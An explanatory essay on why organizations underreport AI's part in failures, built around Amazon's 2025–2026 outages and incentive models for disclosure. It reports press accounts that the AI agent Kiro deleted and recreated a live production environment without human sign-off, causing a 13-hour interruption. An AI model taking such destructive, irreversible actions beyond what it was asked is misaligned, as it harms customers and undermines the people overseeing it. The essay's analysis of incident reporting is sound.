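# Why organizations underreport AI's part in failures, and how to counter it

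## Incidents, postmortems and what counts as AI involvement

When something goes wrong, organizations that run complicated systems, such as software companies, hospitals and airlines, usually write an account of what happened, why, and what they will change. As they hand more work to AI, it is more often part of the chain of events, but the account may not mention it. Underreporting here means the gap between the number of incidents that involve AI and the number that organizations record and disclose as involving AI. Nobody knows how wide the gap is, because unrecorded incidents can't be counted.

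An incident here means an event in which a system caused or contributed to harm, disruption or a breach of its own limits. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and it counts near misses as one kind of incident. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an incident only if it led to actual harm (to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment). It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

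*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the rulebook of a public archive of AI failures, defines a near miss more strictly, requiring that something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power counts, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. A firm whose safeguards catch an AI's mistakes every week may therefore have nothing that the archive's editors would accept, even though its own engineers would want to know about many of those mistakes.

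### What a postmortem is

A postmortem is the written review an organization makes after an incident. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance by the engineers who keep the company's services running, calls for one after downtime past a set threshold, any data loss, intervention by an on-call engineer, a slow fix, or a failure of the monitoring that should have caught the problem. Anyone with a stake may also ask for one. The team writes a draft, and senior engineers check that it is complete and analyzes the causes deeply enough. It then goes to more engineers at the company and into a repository of past incidents. None of the listed triggers concerns the tools involved, so an AI system's part appears in the document only if an author thinks to include it.

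Amazon calls its version of a postmortem a correction of error (COE). *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, distinguishes it from a postmortem by its emphasis on corrective action, though it fits the definition used here. Teams write a summary, a measured account of the impact, and a timeline that starts with the first trigger, such as a bad software release, rather than with the alert. They finish with a list of tasks, each with an owner and a due date. For the analysis they use the "five whys", asking why something happened, then why that cause occurred, and so on until they have the whole chain. In AWS's example, somebody's action caused a problem because of a typo. The typo got through because nothing validated the input, the process had no validation step, and the command-line tool had no such feature. AWS tells teams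 that arrive at "human error" to ask why the error was possible.

The example also shows that the root cause depends on where the authors stop. It is a person who mistyped if they stop at the second answer, but a tool if they continue to the fifth. A root cause is the one cause a report singles out, and a contributing factor is any other condition that made the failure likelier or worse. Under the accident-investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, a contributing factor is anything whose absence would have made the accident less probable or less severe, and naming one assigns no blame.

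IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, thinks the word "cause" does harm in investigation reports. Its position paper *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" in a report of hundreds of pages, so the public hears of a few easily avoided mistakes. Pilots have an interest in this, since the mistakes are often theirs, but investigators in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries have dropped the word or never used it.

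The public normally gets a different document from the internal review. AWS promises a public summary only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact", such as the failure of a large share of a service or a total loss of power. Its page of post-event summaries listed eighteen, from April 2011 to October 2025, each giving the scope of the impact, the contributing factors and the remedies. Internally, Amazon says it uses its reviews to learn from any incident, "irrespective of customer impact". The content shared outside can also differ. AWS's guidance page *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* advises teams to communicate contributing factors "as appropriate, tailored to target audiences". This is reasonable, since customers rarely want a forty-line timeline, but it means that somebody chooses which factors to include.

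### Degrees of AI involvement

AI involvement means that an AI system acted, advised or produced something in the chain of events, whether or not anyone calls it the cause. AI attribution is a statement in a report that AI caused or contributed to the failure. Involvement can be certain even when it is unclear whether AI contributed to the failure. For example, on November 9, 2026, an autonomous bus on a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming large vehicle and struck a stone wall, injuring nobody aboard. In its notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the city identified the bus as autonomous and said the cause was unknown.

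Involvement also comes in degrees. Take an invented online grocer whose checkout fails for an hour on a Saturday, and four ways AI might come into the story:

- The AI acted by itself. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) has permission to delete unused files. It deletes the live price list, and no person sees the command before it runs.
- The AI wrote something a person approved. A coding assistant writes a change to the payment page, and an engineer reads it, misses the bug and approves it.
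- The AI gave advice a person followed. An engineer asks a chatbot how to clear a stuck queue and types in the suggested command, which empties the table of orders.
- The AI was present but irrelevant. A builder cuts the network cable, and the grocer's customer-service chatbot goes down with everything else.

In the second and third cases, a human takes the last step before the failure. A reviewer can truthfully write "an engineer approved a faulty change" or "an engineer ran the wrong command" without mentioning AI. Leaving AI out is harder in the first case, though a reviewer could still accurately describe it as a mistake in setting permissions.

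Atherton and McGregor exclude an event if the particular harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system's action, output or omission. The AI need not be the only cause or even the main one, and saying that it played a part doesn't mean that its maker did anything wrong. The grocer's agent easily passes this test, and the cut cable fails it. The middle cases usually pass, but a sceptical engineer could fairly object that people write payment bugs by hand too, and that the same bad command might have been on an old help page.

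The aviation definition of a contributing factor covers more cases. Suppose the grocer's engineers let through two serious bugs per hundred changes before the coding assistant arrived and three per hundred afterwards, because they now have more code to read and less time to read it. On average, one bug in three is then extra, but no one can tell which. Each bug would probably have happened anyway, so the assistant fails the "probably" test every time. It still meets the aviation definition, which requires only that each failure would have been less likely without it. A company that applies the narrower test will therefore never name the assistant, even when acting in good faith.

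People can also overstate AI's part in a failure. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is built from news articles, has an entry for a November 2026 outage that took down Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot for more than twelve hours. The entry, written by a language model, classes the outage as an AI incident because Copilot malfunctioned too. It also notes that Microsoft denies AI caused the failure. If Microsoft is right, the outage affected an AI system but wasn't caused by one, as with the grocer's cut cable.

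### Four points at which a report can be lost

In the earlier example, a coding assistant wrote a bug and an engineer approved it. Information about the assistant's part has to get past four points before it can reach the public.

At the first point, nobody notices that AI was involved. The change carries the engineer's name, and machine-written code looks much like any other code. Or the grocer bought the payment page from a supplier and doesn't know that the supplier's staff used an AI assistant. The developer builds an AI system and the deployer puts it to use. One firm can do both, but when they are different firms, each may see only its own part of the failure. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of incidents with general-purpose AI to be scattered along the supply chain in this way.

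AI involvement can also go unrecorded after someone notices it. The engineer remembers that AI wrote the code, but the outage was too short to require a postmortem, or the form has no field for it. Sometimes a record exists under another name. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, uses the term "incident analogues" for user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which companies collect without describing them as harms or incidents. He also thinks companies avoid franker records because they could be used against them in court, so a record can be missing either through oversight or as a matter of policy.

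The third loss happens in the review, when the reviewers know the assistant's role but do not name it as a factor. They may have considered it and honestly judged it irrelevant. They may have stopped asking why once they traced the failure to the engineer. Or a manager may have asked them to leave it out. The finished document can read the same in all three cases.

Last, reviewers may identify the AI's role but the organization does not disclose it. This most resembles concealment, and sometimes it is. But a general threshold like the one AWS uses for public summaries would keep many small failures private whatever their cause. An organization can also withhold details out of caution. In late October 2026, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, during a safety test that another firm, Trajectory Labs, was running. Epoch AI published its own incident report,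 which is now in the AI Incident Database, but did not name the models because it had not independently verified which ones were involved.

Small losses at each point where a case can go unreported add up. If four in five cases got past each of four points (an invented figure), only about two in five would reach the public, possibly without anyone having lied. Wherever a case was lost, an outsider sees either an explanation that doesn't mention AI or no explanation at all. The lack of any mention of AI is weak evidence of a cover-up, and equally weak evidence that AI played no part.

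### Where public knowledge comes from

Some of what the public knows comes from the organizations involved, in statements like the AWS summaries and Epoch AI's report. Atherton and McGregor advise their editors that such documents can be authoritative about what an institution did but still be written to protect the institution when they address who was responsible.

Most of the rest comes through the press. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, modeling it on aviation's accident archives. Anyone may submit a report, which can be a news article, a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. Editors then decide whether it describes a specific event that AI helped to produce and that involved harm or near harm. They add later reports of the same event to the same record and describe contested claims as allegations. By mid-November 2026 the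 numbering had reached 1,828. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that it relies on published coverage because no law required reports about AI in general when the project began, so its founders could collect only "public incidents".

The collection also depends on what its editors search for. They added 148 records between May and July 2026, many of them about faked political videos in Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he had searched the local press there and worked backwards, and he warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

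The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automatic. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on about 1,000 events tagged with AI-related terms. One language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a stronger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another, and acknowledges that the result is probably only a subset of what happens worldwide. In mid-November 2026 the monitor held about 19,000 entries, roughly ten times the AI Incident Database's total. Much of the difference must come from definitions and method, since the OECD counts hazards, which that month included a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons. The monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry, which is a problem when a company admits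 AI's part weeks afterwards.

Both collections leave out whatever their sources leave out. The AI Incident Database requires at least one source that establishes AI's involvement. If the grocer tells reporters that a faulty software change broke the checkout but doesn't mention that an AI assistant wrote it, the editors have no grounds for adding a record. When the press does report AI's involvement, the company may dispute it, as Amazon has disputed part of the coverage of its outages in 2025 and 2026.

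Legally required reports are the third source, and self-driving cars show how much they can add. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report a collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these filings with the AI Incident Database's records of autonomous-vehicle incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state received 0 to 22 collision reports. Part of the gap is probably scrapes that no journalist would cover, so it doesn't cleanly measure what the press misses. Few other uses of AI have such a register. McGregor noted in June 2026 that the general AI reporting rules in the European Union and California cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases.

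## How AI drops out of the explanation: Amazon's outages

In early 2026 Amazon published two rebuttals of Financial Times stories that linked AI to Amazon's outages. The newspaper had sources inside the company and had seen internal documents, and Amazon responded in some detail, so outsiders know more about these failures than about most. One outage happened at AWS in December 2025, and the others happened on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Each time, Amazon accepted that an AI tool had been present but denied that AI was the cause.

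### The Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

Kiro is an AI programming agent that Amazon launched in July 2025, uses in-house and sells to customers. On February 19, 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked Kiro to a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December. According to GeekWire, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of servers and settings that software runs in. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment to clear a fault, but deleting a live one cuts customers off until the rebuild finishes. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

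Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", the settings that determine what each account may do. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon added that a misconfigured role, or set of permissions, could cause the same problem with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" and said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

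Much of this is compatible with the newspaper's account. An outage can last thirteen hours and still matter little if few people use the service. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the central allegation, that a Kiro agent deleted a live environment. Corey Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) treats the deletion as fact and adds that Kiro carried it out through CloudFormation, AWS's service for building systems from templates. Quinn is a well-informed critic whose firm helps companies cut their AWS bills, but he gives no source for this. The evidence for what the agent did is therefore the word of unnamed employees, which Amazon has not contradicted.

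The two sides do conflict over a second event. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in at least two recent disruptions. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was denying only that the event had affected AWS, but someone who read only the post could easily conclude that there had been no second event.

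### The retail outages of March 2026

On March 2 Amazon's shopping site showed customers the wrong delivery times at checkout. The problem reportedly caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders (The Safety Mag, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*). Three days later a six-hour failure kept shoppers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon attributed that failure at the time to "a software code deployment" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), a description that would be accurate whether a person or AI had written the code. The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in a week.

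Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, scheduled a "deep dive" into the outages for the regular weekly meeting on March 10. A briefing note for the meeting, seen by the newspaper, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one disrupted a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the list of contributing factors included "novel GenAI usage" for which good practice and safeguards were not yet fully in place.

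Someone then deleted the reference to GenAI-assisted changes from the document. Roytburg (2026) reports this in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, citing the Financial Times, which had viewed both versions. In the earlier version, the pattern of incidents went back to the third quarter.

In its second rebuttal, published on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools "in any way". In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon didn't say which outage followed from the bad advice, so it could be the one that lost 120,000 orders or something much smaller. It didn't mention the deleted phrase either. It said that the Financial Times had corrected "some of its initial assertions", but not which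 ones. Neither Roytburg nor Quinn identifies them, so it is unclear how much of its first story the newspaper withdrew.

The briefing note and the rebuttal could both be accurate. Amazon counted outages from a single week, while the note described a trend over months. The two also used different categories. An engineer who runs a command on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. The deletion may also have been innocent. People write briefing notes before they have finished investigating, and if a suspected factor turns out to explain one incident in four, an editor has good reason to remove it from a sentence about the whole pattern. Someone may equally have removed it because it would look bad in a newspaper, and the edited document would be the same in either case.

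Some retellings overstated AI's part. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), a machine-written entry dated March 10 in its incident monitor, attributes the outages to inadequate review of "AI-generated code" and includes AWS among the affected services. The next day, Amazon denied both points for the March outages. Even the lines the press quoted from the briefing note refer to assisted changes, not generated code.

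Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about the remedy. The newspaper reported, citing an email by Treadwell, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that they don't need this sign-off, and its post called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. But according to Roytburg, CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Safety Mag describes a three-month period in which engineers on affected systems must get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks.

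Amazon may have tightened approvals for every change to critical systems, and either dropped or never adopted a rule that singled out AI. This is a guess, but it would reconcile these reports and make Amazon's denial literally true. It would also mean that the remedy, like the diagnosis, had lost its reference to AI, although it would still cover AI-assisted changes.

### Three tests of whether AI was a cause

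"Was AI the cause?" can mean at least three things:

- **Without the AI:** would the failure have happened anyway? The AI Incident Database's editors apply a version of this test.
- **Likelihood:** did the AI make the failure more probable? This is close to aviation's idea of a contributing factor.
- **Prevention:** would some change to the AI have stopped it?

The without-AI test depends on what the engineer would have done without Kiro. If the Financial Times's sources are right about December, an engineer working by hand might have corrected one setting or restarted one component, and would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment. On that assumption, the outage would not have happened without Kiro. If Quinn is right that the deletion went through CloudFormation, the answer is less clear, because an engineer could have started the same operation by hand, perhaps without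 realizing what it would remove.

The outage would not have happened without the AI, but it also would not have happened without the misconfigured role, because narrower permissions would have made the command to delete fail. When Amazon says that the cause was access controls and "not AI", it presents two necessary conditions as if they were rival explanations.

In the March case, an engineer without an AI tool might have read the same wiki page and made the same mistake. But Amazon says the tool "inferred" the advice, so the page itself may not have contained it. A person reading the page might also have noticed that it was years old. Someone with access to both the page and the AI's answer could probably settle most of this in ten minutes by comparing them.

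Amazon attributes the December case to an overly broad role, which explains why AWS's systems carried out the deletion. But Kiro is supposed to ask before it acts, and the role doesn't explain why that step failed to stop the deletion. How to prevent a repeat depends on the reason. Somebody may have switched the prompts off, in which case Amazon could make a prompt compulsory for any deletion in a live system. Or somebody may have approved the deletion without understanding it, in which case a clearer warning might have been enough.

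For the March outage, the change might be to make the tool ignore stale pages or show engineers the age of the page it relied on. Correcting the wiki would have worked too, and Amazon may have meant this when it said it "updated internal guidance."

The prevention test is easy to pass, however, because a tool or engineer that was cautious enough could prevent almost any mistake. The test identifies where a repair is possible, but not which repair is best or who was at fault.

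### What "any developer tool" leaves open

Amazon mainly argues that the December outage could have happened with any tool. This is almost certainly true, but it only shows that such an outage was possible without AI. The likelihood test depends on how often one would happen without AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers with this overly broad role make 10,000 changes by hand, and one wipes out a live environment. They make another 10,000 similar changes through an agent, and five do. At the manual rate, the agent would have caused one outage, so four of its five, or 80%, are extra. If the agent had also caused only one, none would be extra, and "coincidence" would be a fair description. Amazon's statement that the problem can occur with any tool is true in both cases, and would be true even if the agent were safer than people, so it can't help anyone tell these cases apart.

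Amazon has published no such rates, and its critics don't have them either. The employees counted two AI-involved disruptions in a few months, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times AI was used. According to Engadget, the company's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for its AI coding tool. If AI is used for most of the work, most failures will involve it even if it is harmless. This is the best argument for calling AI's involvement in the disruptions a coincidence.

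The March figures also cover too few incidents to show whether AI tools made changes riskier. This estimate assumes that the outages Amazon reviewed were the four the newspaper counted, that one involved AI, and that AI tools were used in half of all changes. If the tools made no difference to safety, the chance that at most one of the four incidents would involve AI is about 31%. If they doubled the risk of each change they were used in, the chance is about 11%. The result therefore slightly favours the view that the tools were harmless, but if three of the four incidents had involved AI, it would favour the view that they added risk.

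There are reasons to suspect that the rates differ. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Rogelberg that assistants produce more code faster, which can disrupt how a company writes, checks and deploys it. In that case, outages could rise even if each change were as safe as before. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. The survey found that 96% don't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it. Those figures are worrying, but they don't show whether the same developers check colleagues' code more carefully.

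A proper comparison would also have to compare similar tasks. Agents will look safer than they are if engineers give them the routine jobs, and more dangerous than they are if engineers turn to them when a system is already broken and nobody knows why.

### How naming one root cause removes the AI

AWS's own method of analysis, the five whys, can take the AI out of a report without anyone intending it. If the Financial Times's sources are right, the chain for December might run like this:

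1. Why did Cost Explorer stop working? The environment it ran in was gone.
2. Why was it gone? Kiro had deleted it in order to rebuild it.
3. Why could Kiro do that? It was acting for an engineer whose role allowed it.
4. Why did the role allow it? Someone had configured it too broadly.
5. Why did nobody catch that? AWS did not yet require peer review for production access, meaning access to live systems.

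Amazon's public statement gives the fourth answer as the cause, and the safeguard it announced, mandatory peer review, addresses the fifth. The method worked well in one respect, since it led from one day's events to a weakness the company can fix. But the AI appears only in the second and third answers. If a summary has room for only one cause, and its writers sensibly choose the deepest one they can fix, the summary will omit the AI. Every sentence in it is true, and nobody needs to have decided to protect Kiro. A colleague who later searches the company's reviews for failures involving AI agents may not find this one.

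Similarly, Amazon said in its March rebuttal that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". The weak safeguards explain why the error spread, but not why the engineer made it, which Amazon addressed separately when it mentioned the AI tool's bad advice. Because it named only one cause, Amazon had to choose between the two explanations, and it chose the safeguards. Quinn thinks this is a poor defence, since an AI tool that reads stale documents and gives bad advice is still part of how the site broke. The briefing note had a heading for contributing factors, where AI could be listed without being called the cause.

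Amazon doesn't always trace its failures to a person. Engadget notes that the company blamed a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 on a bug in its automation software. Somebody wrote that software and somebody allowed it to run, so asking why a few more times would have led to a human there too. Amazon could fairly answer that the October software malfunctioned, while Kiro did only what its permissions allowed.

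This distinction is useful for ordinary software because engineers can compare what a program did with what its designers specified. An agent given a problem to fix has no comparable specification, so nobody had defined in advance whether deleting the environment would count as a solution or a malfunction. A company can therefore say that the tool worked and the user erred, and an outsider will find it very hard to prove otherwise.

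### The case for Amazon's explanation

Putting access control first makes good engineering sense. If AWS had concluded that Kiro caused the outage, its engineers might have restricted Kiro or waited for a better version, and left the role's permissions unchanged. A faulty script, a stolen password or a tired engineer could later have deleted the same environment. Narrowing the role's permissions protects against all of these. It is also more dependable than instructing an agent to be careful, because a permission system can block a forbidden command every time. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

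Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, also looked at access first. She told TechTarget that, "AI or not", nothing should probably have had that much access without peer review. For an engineer who wants to know what to repair, "the AI did it" can be as unhelpful an answer as "the intern did it". (Engineers who favour blameless postmortems would object to "user error" for the same reason.)

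This is a strong argument about what to fix first, and Amazon may well have chosen the right repair. But it does much less to justify leaving the AI out of the list of factors, since a report can include both the AI and the problem Amazon chose to fix.

Knowing that an AI was involved may also change the fix, because how broad a role can safely be depends on who uses it. Engineers might hold a broad role for years without harm because people hesitate before deleting a live system. The same role is dangerous if given to an agent that deletes live systems as readily as test copies. A team told only that a role was misconfigured will narrow that role, but if it also knows that an agent was using the role, it might give every agent a separate, more limited one.

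### What only the internal records could settle

AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. With that report and the underlying logs, an outsider could check whether Kiro issued the command to delete, whether anyone approved it, and what the engineer had asked for. Press accounts differ even on how the episode began. Engadget reports that engineers deployed Kiro to make certain changes, while Gizmodo reports that the agent was working autonomously when it came across a problem.

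The history of the role's permissions matters as much as the agent's commands. Amazon said that the permissions were broader than expected, but not why. They may have been too broad since long before Kiro existed, which would support Amazon's account. Or someone may have widened them recently so that the agent could work without interruption. In that case the faulty access control would have resulted from using AI, and Amazon's explanation of "access controls, not AI" would be wrong even though the role was misconfigured.

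For the retail outages, useful records would show which incidents made up the "trend", which AI tools were used in each, and why the briefing note was edited. Amazon would also have to show how its reviewers established that no AI-written code was involved. They may have had reliable records of which code came from an AI tool, or asked the engineers, who could have forgotten or had reasons not to mention it.

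Even complete records of these outages would not show whether using AI makes an incident more likely. Amazon would have to count all the changes engineers made with and without AI, including the great majority that caused no trouble, and compare how often each kind led to an incident. The company was already tracking how widely its employees used its AI coding tool, so it may have some of this data.

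## What a company gains and loses by naming AI

Amazon's explanations of its outages may have been correct, but the company also had commercial reasons to prefer them. Many companies that use AI share some of those reasons. Others have a reason to blame an AI system for what was mostly a person's mistake.

### Why naming AI can be costly

The most obvious motive for not naming AI is that the company sells the tool that failed. Engadget notes that Amazon charges customers a monthly fee for Kiro. If Amazon had named Kiro as a cause of the Cost Explorer outage, customers deciding whether to give the agent access to a live system would have had a new reason to wait. "User error" is less worrying, because most buyers probably expect their own staff to set permissions correctly. A seller can also gain from candour, since engineers want to know how a tool fails before they rely on it. But the seller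 would notice cancelled orders immediately, while the gain from candour is slow and hard to measure.

Naming AI as a cause of failure can also worry investors. Amazon projected about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Roytburg describes it as the world's largest spender on AI infrastructure. It had also announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts in four months. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people, though he later attributed the first round of cuts to "culture". Announcing that AI tools had helped break the shopping site would have raised doubts about both the spending and the cuts. One bad week is very little evidence about an investment of that size, but it can still bring embarrassing press coverage. No public evidence shows that anyone at Amazon chose an explanation for this reason.

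Insurance could give companies another reason not to name AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most losses from AI agents currently fall under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, and that insurers are beginning to write exclusions. A company with such an exclusion might lose its payout if it attributes a failure to AI. Hiding the AI is also risky, since an insurer can contest a claim that misstates the facts. Trout and colleagues want insurers to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Companies with those policies would have a reason to name AI, because they would have to show it was involved to be paid.

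A written finding that AI was at fault may also help someone who sues the company.

Naming AI can also affect careers. A manager who has to meet a target like Amazon's reported goal of 80% weekly use has little reason to sign a review that argues for using the tool less. "The AI told me to" can excuse an engineer, but it can also be an admission that he didn't check. A usage target could make it easier to record that AI was involved, since nobody needs to hide using a tool that management demands, but harder to attribute the failure to AI.

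### Employees who hide their own use

A company can't report AI's part in a failure if its staff don't tell it they used AI. Suppose the grocer's engineer who emptied the table of orders had consulted the chatbot through his own account, on his own phone. The company's logs would record the command and his name. When the reviewers asked why he ran it, he would truthfully say he thought it would clear the queue. They would attribute the failure to him in good faith, and neither the company nor its customers would learn that AI gave the advice.

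In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) cite a survey of 13,000 people worldwide, about half of whom had used AI at work. That figure doesn't show how many hid it. But in their own experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people lose trust in colleagues and professionals who admit to using AI, so employees who keep quiet may be right to think that disclosure would hurt them. If the employer also bans unapproved tools, an employee who used one would have to admit to breaking a rule as well as to making the mistake.

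### A simple model of the decision

Suppose that naming AI would cost a company an amount D, which covers lost sales, a lower share price, lawsuits and everything else. If the company stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out. That happens with probability q and costs C. C will usually be larger than D, because the company then has to answer for its silence as well as for the failure. The expected cost of silence is q × C, so silence pays when

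qC < D.

Suppose naming AI would cost a company $10 million (D), exposure would cost it $40 million (C), and the chance of exposure (q) is 0.1. The expected cost of silence is then 0.1 × $40 million = $4 million, which is $6 million less than the cost of naming AI. Naming AI becomes cheaper only when q exceeds D/C, which here is 10/40, or 0.25.

Confessing therefore makes financial sense to a company only if exposure would cost it more than 1/q times as much as a confession, where q is the chance of exposure. If that chance is one in ten and a confession would cost $10 million, the loss the company fears from exposure would have to exceed $100 million.

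Silence can also be good for the people who decide, even when it is bad for the company. The $10 million would come this quarter, under the manager who signed the review, while the $40 million might come in two years, when that manager has a different job.

A company that weighs each incident separately can underestimate the cost of routinely hiding AI's part. Suppose it hides ten such incidents. If each comes out independently of the rest, the expected cost is ten times $4 million, or $40 million, against $100 million for naming AI every time. But one discovery might lead journalists or regulators to the other nine. The chance that at least one of the ten comes out is about 65%, and if each still costs $40 million, all ten together would cost $400 million. The expected cost then rises to about $260 million.

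The model leaves out conscience and what a company learns from an honest review, so some companies will disclose even when the model predicts they would do better by staying silent. Still, the model shows that a company that isn't unusually dishonest can have a reason to stay silent, even when exposure would hurt it badly.

### Why silence isn't read as a confession

The model assumes that a company loses nothing by staying silent until someone discovers the truth. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that people can infer bad news from silence itself.

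Suppose four companies each have an outage. AI played no part in one, a small part in another, a large part in the third, and was the only cause of the fourth. Customers know that every company has investigated, and each company can prove what it found at no cost. The company whose AI played no part will do so. Customers then assume that AI played some part at the three silent companies and, unable to tell them apart, judge each by the average of the three. The company where AI played a small part is better than that average, so it discloses too. Of the two that remain, the one where AI played a large part would rather admit it than have customers suspect worse. The last company can stay silent, but customers will then know that AI was the only cause of its outage.

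Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how this chain can break. In his model, investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. They therefore judge all silent companies by the group's average, so a company with bad news can look better by staying silent.

AI failures often look like Dye's case. Customers who read about a "faulty software change" don't know whether AI wrote it, or whether the company itself knows, because its engineers may have hidden their chatbot use. That uncertainty protects a company that does know and stays silent. A company whose AI played no part could say so, but any company can make that claim, and proving it might require opening its logs to outsiders.

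Silence protects a company less when customers already suspect that AI contributed to a failure. With the same invented figures, assume that suspicion costs the company D, the $10 million cost of naming AI, multiplied by the probability customers assign to AI's having contributed. If that probability is 5%, suspicion costs $0.5 million. With the one-in-ten chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence is 0.9 × $0.5 million + 0.1 × $40 million = $4.45 million, far less than $10 million. At 80%, the expected cost of silence rises to $11.2 million, and the company would do better to name AI. The two options cost the same when the probability is two-thirds.

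Silence should therefore protect companies less as AI tools spread and people come to suspect AI in most failures. But customers may also get used to AI failures, which would reduce D.

### How people judge a company whose AI fails

Managers may also be wrong about D. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers respond to a company's mistake, depending on whether an algorithm or a person made it. In a preliminary test, 403 adults read about an investment firm, and some of them learned that it had lost its clients' money. Those who did rated the firm 4.55 on average if an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 if a manager had, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. When there was no error, ratings did not differ between a firm that relied on algorithms and one that relied on people.

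The leniency also showed in donations. In another experiment, 157 people read about a retailer whose charity campaign had called Covid-19 a "Chinese virus". They could then donate some of their $1.50 payment through the retailer. Those who blamed an algorithm for the slogan gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents from those who blamed the managers. A third experiment, on a car recall, may explain the difference. Participants held an algorithm less responsible than an employee because they thought it less capable of thinking and planning.

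If this were the whole story, companies would be rushing to name AI. But the leniency disappeared when Srinivasan and Abi gave the algorithm a human name or described it as machine learning, meaning that it learns from past data:

| What went wrong | A person erred | A plain algorithm erred | A more human-like algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses (372 participants) | 3.63 | 4.25 | 3.74 (named "Charles") |
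| Offensive posts on Twitter (310 participants) | 4.20 | 4.76 | 4.21 (machine learning) |

*Average rating of the company; higher is better.*

The kind of task mattered too. In one experiment, 400 people considered a case in which a university had wrongly turned away Asian-American applicants. They judged an algorithm less harshly than employees when the error involved test scores, but more harshly when it had misjudged applicants' personalities. Today's AI systems learn from data, often have names, and take on tasks that call for judgment, so they are much more like the algorithms that received no leniency than the ones people treated leniently.

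People also generalize more from an AI's failure than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose care hours the state had cut sharply. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong too, and the second group rated the same for a person in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The effect was almost the same in a nationally representative sample and in a sample of technology workers.

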